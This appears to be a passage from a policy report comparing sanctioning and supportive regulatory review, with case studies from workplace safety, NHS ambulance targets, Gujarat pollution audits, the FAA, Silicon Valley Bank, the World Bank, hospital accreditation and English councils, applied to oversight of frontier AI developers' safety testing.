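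In *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*, Foley, Fan and colleagues (2012) matched enforcement and consultation visits from 1999 to 2008 with injury claims from individual workplaces. They included only stable, single-location firms with at least ten full-time employees, and adjusted for each workplace's size, industry and earlier claims. The rate of claims for injuries that kept people off work fell by 4% after an inspection, relative to workplaces with no inspection, and by 20% after a citation. The 20% figure excludes musculoskeletal injuries such as back strains, so the two are not directly comparable, but Foley and colleagues conclude that inspections with citations work better than those without.

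The researchers are more tentative about consultations. The cost of claims fell substantially after both kinds of visit, but they say only that consultations may also have reduced the rate of claims. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, which runs both programmes and published the research, is more confident. Its *Effectiveness of compliance activities* describes the same study as strong evidence that both kinds of visit reduce claims.

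The agency didn't assign these visits at random. Employers who ask for a consultation probably already want to improve. Every workplace that received a citation had a violation to fix, so some of the 20% may reflect how much room these workplaces had to improve. Employers also had to correct what the consultants found, so the study doesn't show what advice achieves when employers can ignore it.

The study's figures come from injury claims, which workers file with their doctors' help, so an employer can't lower the rate by writing down a different number, although it can discourage workers from claiming.

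*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covers 43 studies from many places, selected from 11,947 citations. It found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate to limited evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Foley also co-wrote the review, so it isn't a fully independent check on the Washington result.

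No regulator can inspect every workplace or fine every violation. Tompa, of the Canadian research institute IWH, suggests that publishing the names of employers that don't comply might extend the deterrent to more employers. England tried something similar with its public health service.

### Star ratings for ambulances

The four countries of the United Kingdom had much the same health policy until 1999, when Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland gained control of their own. From 2001, England gave each hospital trust (a public body that runs hospitals) a public rating of zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. It later rated ambulance trusts too. A minister called the first 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan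 and Hood, 2006) associates this idea with Ayres and Braithwaite's responsive regulation.

Wales and Scotland set targets without publicly ranking hospitals or penalising managers who missed targets. In both countries, people in the health service complained that failing organisations received extra money. Their approach is softer than England's, but it isn't quite supportive review, which would use the money to correct the failure.

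All four UK countries eventually adopted the same ambulance target of reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within 8 minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared the results. England reached 75% on average from 2003. Wales missed the target, so its government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those as well. Scotland also stayed below 60%, and Northern Ireland managed 51% in 2005–06. Lack of money doesn't explain the Welsh result, because Wales spent more per person than rural ambulance services in England.

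English trusts improved most where the ratings put the most pressure on them. The table shows how many trusts met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 in the last.

| Standard | Weight in the star rating | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 | Trusts meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
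| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Minor target for most of the period | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

Some of the reported improvement in ambulance response times was false, because staff at around a third of trusts had "corrected" the times of late arrivals. England's health inspectorate plotted the response times, expecting the number of responses to fall gradually as times got longer. In some trusts, the number spiked at 8 minutes and dropped suddenly just after. The inspectors used the calls recorded between 7 and 8 minutes to predict how many should fall between 8 and 9, and in most of the suspicious cases the recorded number was outside the range that chance would explain.

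The inspectorate estimated that the worst of these corrections raised a trust's reported performance by at most 6%, while some trusts had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore conclude that the ratings led to substantial real gains.

That estimate covers only one way to cheat, though. Each trust decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, and Bevan and Hood report that the proportion ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues chose a call's category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time. The inspectorate found hard evidence of this at only one trust. But in 2006, after whistleblowers contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had changed a call's category after the ambulance had arrived.

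Exposure didn't always stop the practice, either. The inspectorate had identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders by 2003. Auditors later found that its control room had altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

A faster response is also only a means to saving lives. Bevan and Hamblin cite a Scottish study of cardiac arrest patients reached by ambulance within 14 minutes. Only 6% survived to leave hospital, and the study estimated that 8% to 10% would have done so if ambulances had arrived within 8 or 5 minutes. The star ratings didn't measure survival, so they couldn't show whether faster responses saved more patients in England. The National Audit Office later found that some trusts met the target by sending more vehicles than a call needed, then standing down the extra ones (*Transforming NHS ambulance services*).

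### Waiting lists and emergency departments

England also set a maximum wait for non-emergency hospital treatment, which fell in stages from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months in 2005. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) estimated the effect by comparing England with Scotland before and after the policy began. The share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6 months fell by about 20%, and the share who had waited more than a year fell by nearly 60%.

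The size of the gap differed between published and unpublished data. Scotland kept some patients on a "deferred" list, where they had no guaranteed waiting time, and its published statistics left out many people waiting for treatment. Scotland's published figures could therefore also mislead, even though it rarely penalised managers.

A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), used a measure that was harder to manipulate. English managers were held accountable for the number of patients on the active waiting list, but the paper measured how long admitted patients had waited since a doctor decided to admit them. The average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait at the 90th percentile (longer than nine in ten patients' waits) fell by 55 days. Admissions for non-emergency treatment rose by 11%.

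There was little sign that hospitals achieved this by neglecting other patients. The policy had no measurable effect on emergency admissions or on how long patients stayed. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 16%.

But hospitals also made their lists look shorter. They could suspend a patient who wasn't ready for treatment, or remove one who no longer needed it, and neither counted towards the target. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated by the end of the quarter. For each percentage point of extra pressure, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the quarter, removed about 14 more from its list and suspended about 8 more. So for every 40 extra patients it treated,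 about 22 others no longer counted towards the target, though some of them may have had good reasons to leave the list. The researchers found no harm to the quality of care, but acknowledge that their measures cover only patients who received treatment.

Bevan and Hood report that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. They also describe a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The hospital may have reported its waiting times for new patients accurately, so an audit of those figures alone would have missed the harm.

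Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. By 2004–05, official figures showed that they did so for 96% of patients, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this, up from 69% in 2002–03. Patients' memories are imperfect, but their accounts suggest that waits did improve, though less than the official figures implied.

A target that distorts medical decisions can still do a lot of good. An abstract by the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, which appears in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), reports that this target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their mortality by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients to expensive hospital beds, but the researchers think the shorter waits, not the extra admissions, reduced mortality.

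### Shame, or the threat of losing a job

England's chief executives faced both public embarrassment and possible dismissal, so we can't tell from the UK comparison which mattered more. Bevan and Hamblin think embarrassment was central, partly because of an experiment in Wisconsin by Judith Hibbard and colleagues, who compared three groups of hospitals. The first group's rates of deaths and complications appeared in a report that the researchers publicised through newspapers, libraries and the web. Only managers saw the findings for the second group, and the third group received no report.

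Hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups. They didn't lose patients, and their managers hadn't expected them to, but managers of hospitals with poor scores worried about reputation. The private report is much like a supportive review that tells a developer what is wrong and leaves the developer to act.

Publicity can also give doctors a reason to avoid complicated cases. New York State has published death rates for heart surgery since 1989, naming hospitals with unusually poor results. By 1992 the state had the lowest death rate in the country after allowing for how ill the patients were. But researchers have found that such reports encourage surgeons to turn away the most complicated cases.

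### Teachers who changed the answers

Schools offer a clearer test of whether a reported gain is real, because pupils can take another exam. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt studied elementary school tests in Chicago from 1993 to 2000. To detect teachers who had altered answer sheets, they looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for unlikely patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers.

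Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardized tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary school classrooms each year. Cheating became more common after the stakes rose in 1996, when Chicago began to put schools with low reading scores on probation and to hold back pupils who did badly.

In 2002 Chicago let Jacob and Levitt choose about 120 classes to retest, with tighter control of the answer sheets. Classes they suspected of cheating lost more than a year's worth of progress on average, while classes with large gains but no suspicious answers mostly kept their gains. The original scores alone couldn't separate good teachers from dishonest ones, so a district that rewarded every large gain would have rewarded both.

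### An accurate diagnosis that changed nothing

A supportive review removes much of the reason to falsify, but it may also remove the pressure to improve. *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?* (2020), by the economists Karthik Muralidharan and Abhijeet Singh, reports a test of such a review in 1,774 randomly selected schools in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Each school received a detailed assessment, ratings and an improvement plan written for its own problems. Staff faced no new consequences if their school failed to improve.

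The school assessment programme had no effect on how the schools operated or how much their pupils learned, even though nearly all the schools completed their assessments and the ratings contained real information about school quality. Officials still considered it a success, and India expanded it to more than 600,000 schools. Interviews with local staff suggested that its main effect was more reporting and paperwork.

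The Indian schools produced useful assessments but then carried on as before. This is almost the reverse of what happened in England, where penalties improved services but gave managers a reason to alter the records. Facilities with poor compliance records that disclosed violations under the EPA's Audit Policy seem to have improved just as little as the Indian schools.

The trial is strong evidence against relying on diagnosis and planning alone, but weaker evidence against more practical help. A reviewer that lends engineers to a developer to run a missing safety test does part of the work itself, whereas an improvement plan leaves all the work to its recipients.

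### Changing who pays the auditor

In England, the organisations under pressure recorded their own performance. Pollution regulators often rely on self-reported data too. In the United States, plants measure their own wastewater discharges and report them to regulators. Research on whether plants comply, including Earnhart and Glicksman's work on wastewater limits, therefore depends partly on the plants' honesty.

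An outside auditor can help, but not if the auditor needs to please the plant being audited. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), tested a way to fix this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the state regulator. Officially, an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

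The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, so a plant could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The fee didn't depend on what the auditor reported.
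3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not when.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, while the auditors had reported only 7%. Like the ambulance staff, the auditors often recorded a narrow pass. They placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% belonged there.

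Across all pollutants, ordinary audits overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new system reduced this overstatement by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some auditors still under-reported pollution, and 39% of particulate readings under the new system fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore can't explain the result.

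The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most.

The experiment did not make the penalties for pollution harsher. The regulator could already close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it had disconnected about 10% of these plants at least once in the year before the study. False audits had been protecting the worst polluters. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, which probably explains why they responded most. However, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system didn't significantly change that.

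Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business despite the back-checks. An auditor could also take both the higher fee and a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. There is some evidence that the accuracy payments added to the effect in the second year, but it doesn't come from the random assignment.

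### When a penalty buys a real improvement

Raising the penalty for missing a target doesn't by itself make honest improvement more attractive than cheating, because both avoid the penalty. A hypothetical ambulance trust can meet its target by spending £1 million on extra crews, or appear to meet it by spending £10,000 to alter its records, with a 5% chance of exposure that would cost it £5 million. Cheating costs £260,000 on average, so a trust that cares only about money will cheat whether the penalty for missing the target is £2 million or £20 million. If regular audits raise the chance of exposure to 20%, cheating costs £1.01 million on average, and hiring crews becomes slightly cheaper.

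Real organisations were more honest than this. In the English studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of health organisations manipulated their figures, although nobody audited the whole system. Managers may have feared being caught more than the odds justified, or they may have wanted to help patients. But Bevan and Hood warn that honest managers can learn from watching others that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. They also suspect that the government had a reason not to look for cheating, because it wanted to announce good results. Whoever checks the figures should therefore be independent of the organisation under review and have no stake in the regulator's success.

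Penalties worked best where staff knew how to improve what the regulator measured. Ambulance trusts could match shifts to busy periods, and factories could cut emissions. If a developer faced a penalty for failing a test of dangerous behaviour that nobody knew how to prevent, it could only delay its model or make the result look better.

A frontier developer's own safety testing is most like the English ambulance service. The developer may run the test, record the result and decide whether an event counts as a serious incident, knowing where the threshold lies. The inspectors who caught the ambulance trusts had thousands of calls to plot, but a developer may produce only a few important results for each model. That is too few to show a suspicious spike, so a reviewer would have to examine the original records or repeat the test.

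The auditors that AI developers are now hiring under the White House accord have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors did before the reform. Random assignment and central payment could remove much of it if there were enough qualified auditors who didn't also want other work from the developers. A model test may be easier to repeat than a pollution reading, because a reviewer with the same version of the model can rerun the test under nearly identical conditions, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

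A difference between an audit and its back-check would be harder to interpret for AI models than for pollution. Pollution inspectors used the same equipment and standard methods, so a large gap between two readings suggested that something was wrong with the audit. Two honest teams testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack might get different results because one tried harder or used better tools. Paying auditors for agreeing with the back-check could then discourage them from testing more thoroughly than the checkers did.

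A developer can train a model on the questions in a safety test, or on very similar ones, and get a good score that is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A reviewer can check for this with new questions that the developer hasn't seen, which are a closer equivalent to Chicago's second exam.

Workplace safety is the poorest match for frontier AI. Washington could count injury claims from many firms over ten years, and the claims came from people outside management. The worst harms that frontier AI might cause are rare or have never happened, so a reviewer can't rely on a falling accident rate to tell whether its penalties are working.

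## When supportive review hides shortfalls

Auditors in Gujarat hid pollution by reporting false readings for the plants that paid them, but a supportive reviewer can hide a shortfall without reporting anything false. It may accept a developer's promise to fix a problem and never check that the fix was made, or keep its warnings confidential until it is too late for others to act on them.

The five cases below come from aviation, banking, development aid, hospitals and local government. They show how supportive review fails, and whether a harsher reviewer would have done better. They are on record because someone eventually investigated, so they can't show how often supportive review fails.

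### When a report takes the place of a repair

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s regularly for fuselage cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed these inspections, and it reported this to the FAA the next day. By then it had been violating the order for up to nine months without the FAA noticing.

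The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) describes what followed. Southwest should have grounded the 46 affected aircraft, and the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline should have made sure that it did. Instead, the inspector encouraged Southwest to file a formal report under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which spares airlines a penalty. The FAA accepted the report on 19 March. Southwest then stated that it was complying with the order, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. But these aircraft carried about 145,000 passengers on 1,451 flights in the eight days after the airline first told the FAA. Two other FAA inspectors and some Southwest officials said that the principal inspector had knowingly allowed this. When Southwest finally inspected the aircraft,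 it found cracks in five of them.

Under the disclosure programme, the FAA was supposed to waive a penalty only if the airline had a comprehensive solution to the problem it reported, but nobody checked. Southwest broke four safety orders a total of eight times between December 2006 and the first half of 2008. The FAA kept accepting the airline's reports as cooperation, although a series of similar reports was good evidence that the earlier repairs had failed.

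The same inspector could accept and close a report, and the inspector's manager didn't have to read it. A former FAA inspector ran Southwest's disclosure programme. This person had reported to the principal inspector at the FAA, and had gone from inspecting the airline to managing its compliance in two weeks.

The Inspector General also blamed a customer service initiative that the FAA launched in 2003. The initiative defined customers as the people and companies that asked for FAA certificates and services, so in practice it served airlines and repair stations more than passengers. An inspector who thinks of an airline as a customer will probably see grounding its fleet as bad service.

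Several people inside the FAA knew something was wrong. One of the two inspectors who later became whistleblowers had raised concerns about Southwest in 2003, and by 2006 was urging a review of the airline's whole system for following safety orders, which the FAA had last reviewed in 1999. By April 2007 an internal review had found the principal inspector complicit, but the FAA didn't begin enforcement against Southwest until November. Meanwhile, the FAA received an anonymous complaint against one of the whistleblowers. It never substantiated the complaint, but took the whistleblower off oversight duties for five months, while it only moved the principal inspector to another office.

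The public learned the details in 2008 through a congressional investigation. The FAA had proposed a fine of more than $10 million by the time of the Inspector General's report. *FAA inspectors cozy up to airlines* (Center for Public Integrity, 2008) repeats the Inspector General's warning that such programmes depended on "the integrity of the people using them".

The FAA defended voluntary disclosure on the grounds that it reveals problems the agency might not otherwise learn about. That is a fair point here, because Southwest found the missed inspections and the FAA had not. If the airline had expected a $10 million fine for confessing, it might have inspected the aircraft and said nothing. The Inspector General recommended having a second official review each report, checking whether earlier repairs had worked, and making former inspectors wait, for example two years, before representing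 an airline they had inspected, but didn't propose abolishing the programme. An independent team that reviewed the FAA the same year also made recommendations on voluntary disclosure and the agency's culture, according to AeroSafety World (2008).

The FAA had the power to waive the fine and still ground the aircraft until Southwest had inspected them. It failed more by not making Southwest correct the problem than by not penalizing the airline.

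The FAA rejected one recommendation, to rotate supervisory inspectors between offices. It estimated that moving its principal inspectors every three years would cost $12 million a year. Rotating reviewers of frontier AI would be even harder, because few people have the skills and many of them have worked together.

### When warnings stay confidential

Bank supervisors do much of their work through confidential advice. They examine a bank, record its weaknesses as "findings", and expect managers to fix them by a deadline. If the bank misses the deadline, supervisors can lower its rating, negotiate an agreement or issue a public order.

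Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its supervision seven weeks later. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. From 2017 to 2021 supervisors had rated its governance as satisfactory, even though they repeatedly noted weak risk management. They saw problems with how it managed the risk of rising interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but didn't make this a formal finding until November 2022. In August 2022 they started preparing an agreement that would commit the bank to repairs, but they still hadn't delivered it when the bank failed.

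Depositors and investors knew none of this, because supervisory findings and ratings are confidential. They could see from the bank's accounts that its bonds had lost value as interest rates rose, but not that its supervisors doubted its managers. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day.

The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had done too little about the vulnerabilities they did find. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The review attributed this partly to a change in the stance of supervisory policy. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the banking blog bankregblog,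 called such conclusions the most interesting in the review and also the most nebulous. That seems right, because it is hard to prove that a change of tone among senior officials made an examiner wait longer before acting.

Each extension of a repair deadline can look reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrepaired weakness has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any quarter. A supervisor who gives the bank one more quarter takes a small risk to avoid a certain argument. After twelve such extensions, the chance that a disaster has happened is about 22%. An open finding also makes it look as if someone is dealing with the problem, since the supervisor has identified the weakness and the bank has a plan.

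Supervisors have a serious reason to keep bank findings secret, since publishing a bad rating could start the run they want to prevent. It is also uncertain how much a harsher supervisor would have achieved. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the Federal Reserve's emphasis on a 2018 relaxation of bank rules, and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. A fine in 2021 would not have stopped rates from rising, but supervisors already had the power to order the bank to reduce its exposure to rising rates, which might have saved it.

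The argument for secrecy is weaker for AI developers. Customers who learn that a developer skipped a safety test may leave, but they can't destroy the company in a day. Some details, such as how to get round a model's safeguards, could help attackers and should stay confidential, but the fact that a finding is two years overdue rarely needs to be secret.

### When staff grade their own projects

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads and power lines. The team in charge of each project rates its progress along the way and writes a self-evaluation at the end. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), a separate part of the World Bank, then checks the self-evaluation, usually without visiting the project.

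IEG examined this system in the World Bank's *Behind the Mirror* (2016), drawing on interviews with 110 managers and staff, workshops and project data. It found that progress ratings were not always accurate, because teams monitored their projects poorly and reported on them optimistically. Team leaders had little incentive to warn of problems. Many mid-term reviews happened late, and so did the corrections to projects. Weak evidence of results was a factor in 70% of the cases where IEG lowered a team's final rating.

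A project's team leader is likely to be the first person to know that it is in trouble, and also writes its progress rating. Senior managers, the Board and the public depend on ratings that start with team leaders. IEG checks the final rating after the project has closed, when it is too late to help the people the project was for.

The evaluation describes pressure on staff but doesn't document anyone losing a job for being frank. Managers paid more attention to the volume of lending than to results, and pressed teams about the "disconnect", the gap between a team's rating and IEG's. Tracking the disconnect should discourage inflated final ratings, but it doesn't reward a team for admitting a problem halfway through. Staff also felt that being graded against objectives set years earlier left little room to innovate or change course. Like the orchestras that switched to easier music, a team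 can protect itself by promising only what it is sure to deliver.

Advocates of supportive review can cite this case as evidence. The ratings were the part of the system most like sanctioning review, and IEG thought an excessive focus on them had damaged candour. Staff thought more highly of the studies they did voluntarily, when they wanted to learn something. IEG recommended more of these studies and favoured "safe space" meetings for discussing problems. The World Bank's managers replied that one report could not serve learning and accountability equally well. They added that IEG's checks affected teams' candour, and IEG accepted part of the responsibility.

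Making the ratings matter more would therefore probably have made the reports look better without improving the projects. Removing the Independent Evaluation Group's (IEG's) separate judgement would not have helped either, because the Board would have had little way to tell an optimistic rating from an accurate one. IEG's *Learning from Evaluation* adds that the reports cost millions of dollars a year, and that the people who write them often learn something while the organisation as a whole learns disappointingly little.

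### When the reviewer also sells advice

A US hospital must meet federal safety conditions before it can treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Most hospitals show that they meet these conditions by getting accredited by a private body, usually the Joint Commission. In 1986 the Joint Commission set up an affiliate, now called Joint Commission Resources, which sells hospitals advice on how to get accredited.

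In this case, unlike the others, a second group of reviewers checked the same organisations. For years, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had state inspectors survey a sample of hospitals within 60 days of their accreditation survey. The inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. The table's first row comes from *Medicare* (2004), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, and covers only the Joint Commission. The other rows come from CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) and cover all the hospital accreditors.

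| Fiscal years | Hospitals in the sample | Hospitals where the state found serious deficiencies | Of those, hospitals where the accreditor missed them | Missed, as a share of hospitals with serious deficiencies | Missed, as a share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 78% | 25% |
| 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 88% | 42% |
| 2020 (to March) | 40 | 19 | 18 | 95% | 45% |

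Patients saw only that these hospitals were accredited. CMS reported the results to Congress using the last column, which it calls the disparity rate, and GAO objected that this measure can mask poor performance. Suppose state inspectors find serious deficiencies at 40 of 200 hospitals, and the accreditor missed them at 20. The disparity rate is 10%. If inspectors later find serious deficiencies at only 10 of 200 hospitals and the accreditor missed them at all 10, the rate improves to 5%, even though the accreditor has gone from catching half of the deficient hospitals to catching none.

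An accreditor that also sells advice has two reasons to be lenient. Hospitals that fail may stop buying, and a failure at a hospital that has just paid for advice suggests that the advice was bad. The Joint Commission and its consulting affiliate have had a firewall since 1987, intended among other things to stop the consultants from telling the accreditors which hospitals are clients. But GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) found that the Joint Commission kept substantial control over the affiliate, that one compliance officer served both organisations, and that CMS had no oversight of the consulting business. The Joint Commission (2019) later defended the firewall to CMS and said that its highest priority was the integrity of accreditation. Even if the firewall keeps surveyors from learning which hospitals are clients, the Joint Commission still has an interest in keeping those clients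 happy.

The figures don't show that selling advice caused the missed deficiencies, because they don't compare hospitals that bought advice with those that didn't. The way surveys were conducted is another plausible cause. *The External Review of Hospital Quality* (1999), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, described fast, tightly scheduled surveys with an educational purpose. Surveyors tended to let hospital staff choose the medical records for review, and often arrived knowing little about the hospital's particular problems. Until 2006, the Joint Commission also generally told hospitals in advance when it would survey them.

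The Joint Commission had some good replies to the comparison. It told GAO that it got too little credit for deficiencies that it had found and hospitals had fixed before the state inspectors arrived. Conditions can also get worse in 60 days. In the more recent data, an accreditor that catches three of a hospital's four serious deficiencies still counts as having missed the hospital. In the earlier sample, state inspectors found serious deficiencies in only about 2% of the 11,000 requirements they checked.

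The state inspectors were the harsher reviewers in this case, and they caught more than the accreditors did. But they didn't have time to take over the accreditors' work. In 1997, half of the hospitals without accreditation had gone more than three years without a state survey, and some had waited as long as eight, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The office wanted a balance between what it called "collegial" and "regulatory" oversight, with accreditors leaning towards the first and states towards the second.

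Penalties existed here too, but they fell on the hospitals. A hospital that failed a state survey came under state supervision and could eventually lose its Medicare payments. The Joint Commission faced much less risk because its authority came from a statute. As of GAO's 2004 report, CMS couldn't put the Commission's hospital programme on probation or withdraw its approval. Congress ended this special status in 2008, but the accreditors' results didn't obviously improve. Plunkett reports in *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* that the disparity rate was 46% in fiscal year 2016, up from 38% and 39% in earlier years.

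In June 2026, CMS acted on the conflict of interest. Its new rule restricts the advice that accreditors can sell to the facilities they accredit and makes accreditors with unacceptable scores publish a plan to improve (CMS, 2026). Accreditors may not run practice surveys for a facility before its first accreditation survey or in the 12 months before a later one, according to RISE Health's *CMS tightens oversight of accrediting organizations*. The rule takes effect in June 2027.

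However, CMS has stopped the repeat surveys that produced the table. It suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and when checks resumed in 2024, observers accompanied the accreditor's team instead of conducting a separate survey. In its 1999 report, the watchdog considered this method promising because the old comparisons were slow and used different standards. Observers can judge a surveyor's skill, but surveyors know they are being watched, so the new scores may be a poor guide to ordinary visits.

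### When reviewers need an invitation

In 2015 the government closed the Audit Commission, a national body that had inspected and rated English councils. By then the Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, had developed a gentler alternative called a corporate peer challenge. A team of councillors and senior officials from other councils spends about four days at a council, then gives it advice. Councils originally volunteered for this, and no law required them to publish the result or act on it.

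Several councils later ran out of money. Thurrock, east of London, had borrowed more than £1 billion, much of it from other councils, and put hundreds of millions into solar-farm investments. A few officials understood these deals, but most councillors and residents knew little about them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism began to expose the investments in 2020. In December 2022 the council issued a section 114 notice, a formal declaration that it could not balance its budget.

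The MJ, a magazine for local government managers, reported that peer reviewers had failed to stop a run of these notices. The LGA's director of improvement, Dennis Skinner, replied that the Audit Commission hadn't stopped them in its day either. He also doubted that a peer challenge could have spotted what Thurrock was doing with its investments. He was probably right, since peer reviewers visit for four days and mostly read what the council gives them. A financial audit is a much better way to examine complicated loans, but by then the audits of many English councils were years late. Residents may mistake a friendly peer report for evidence that somebody has checked the accounts.

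Some peers also softened what they did find. One told The MJ that teams sometimes held back hard messages, and that some colleagues gave councils more credit "if they are nice people and clearly trying". Peers who work in the same small profession as the people they review may later work with them or be reviewed by them.

Some councils were not frank even without the threat of a bad rating. The Local Government Association's *Rising to the Challenge* (2017) found that the self-assessments councils wrote for their peers often described past performance instead of future challenges, and urged councils to abandon their "inspection mind set". Leaders gave a more favourable account in the association's *Rising to the challenge* (2019). They valued private conversations at the end of each day as a safe place to be honest, unlike inspections, where the main task was to look good. Both accounts may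 be true, because a leader can be candid in a private talk and still approve a flattering document. But the favourable account comes from people who had chosen to be reviewed and had an interest in defending that choice.

Councils that never asked for a review left a bigger gap. The MJ reported that Josh Goodman, who ran the Office for Local Government, a government watchdog, called going a very long time without one a "clear early warning sign". Leicestershire's chief executive disagreed, saying the council did not find peer challenge particularly valuable. Refusal is therefore ambiguous evidence, because a well-run council may think it has better uses for its time. Still, a report covered by The MJ recorded a concern that councils unwilling to accept constructive challenge were at risk of poor performance.

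The government now pays for the reviews and expects every council to have one at least every five years, according to the Local Government Association's *Corporate, finance and governance peer challenge programme*. The association's report for 2023/24 explains that peers return after about ten months to check progress, and that the council must publish what they find. These rules make a bad review harder to hide, but they don't make a generous one more accurate. The MJ's *Peers praise 'effective and visible' Croydon leadership* reports that reviewers admired the chief executive and mayor of Croydon, a south London council that had already issued several section 114 notices. In 2025 ministers sent commissioners to Croydon because its finances were getting worse. The praise may have been deserved, since good leaders can inherit impossible debts, but residents could learn little from it about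 whether the council could pay its bills.

Throughout this period, ministers could send in commissioners, but they generally did so after a council was already in serious trouble, because the peer reviews were not designed to give them earlier warning. Like the peer reviewers, evaluators who depend on an AI developer's consent need to be invited back.

### What a harsher reviewer would have changed

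The regulators of Southwest and Silicon Valley Bank already had severe penalties and didn't use them, so more powers would have made little difference. In both cases, the people who had been working with the company also decided whether to escalate, and escalating meant admitting that their own approach had failed. An automatic rule could have taken that decision away from them. For example, a finding that is still unresolved after its second deadline could go to an official who has never worked with the company.

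A tougher approach might have made the World Bank's reports less candid. In hospitals, the tougher approach found more problems, but inspectors could visit only a sample. English councils mainly needed somebody qualified to read the accounts. In all three cases, the people who could act received too little information from sources that neither the reviewed organisation nor its usual reviewer controlled.

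Even before a disaster happens, an outsider could check a reviewer's records, or in some cases just its published reports, for the signs below. None of them proves that the reviewer is hiding anything, but each is a good reason to send someone else to look.

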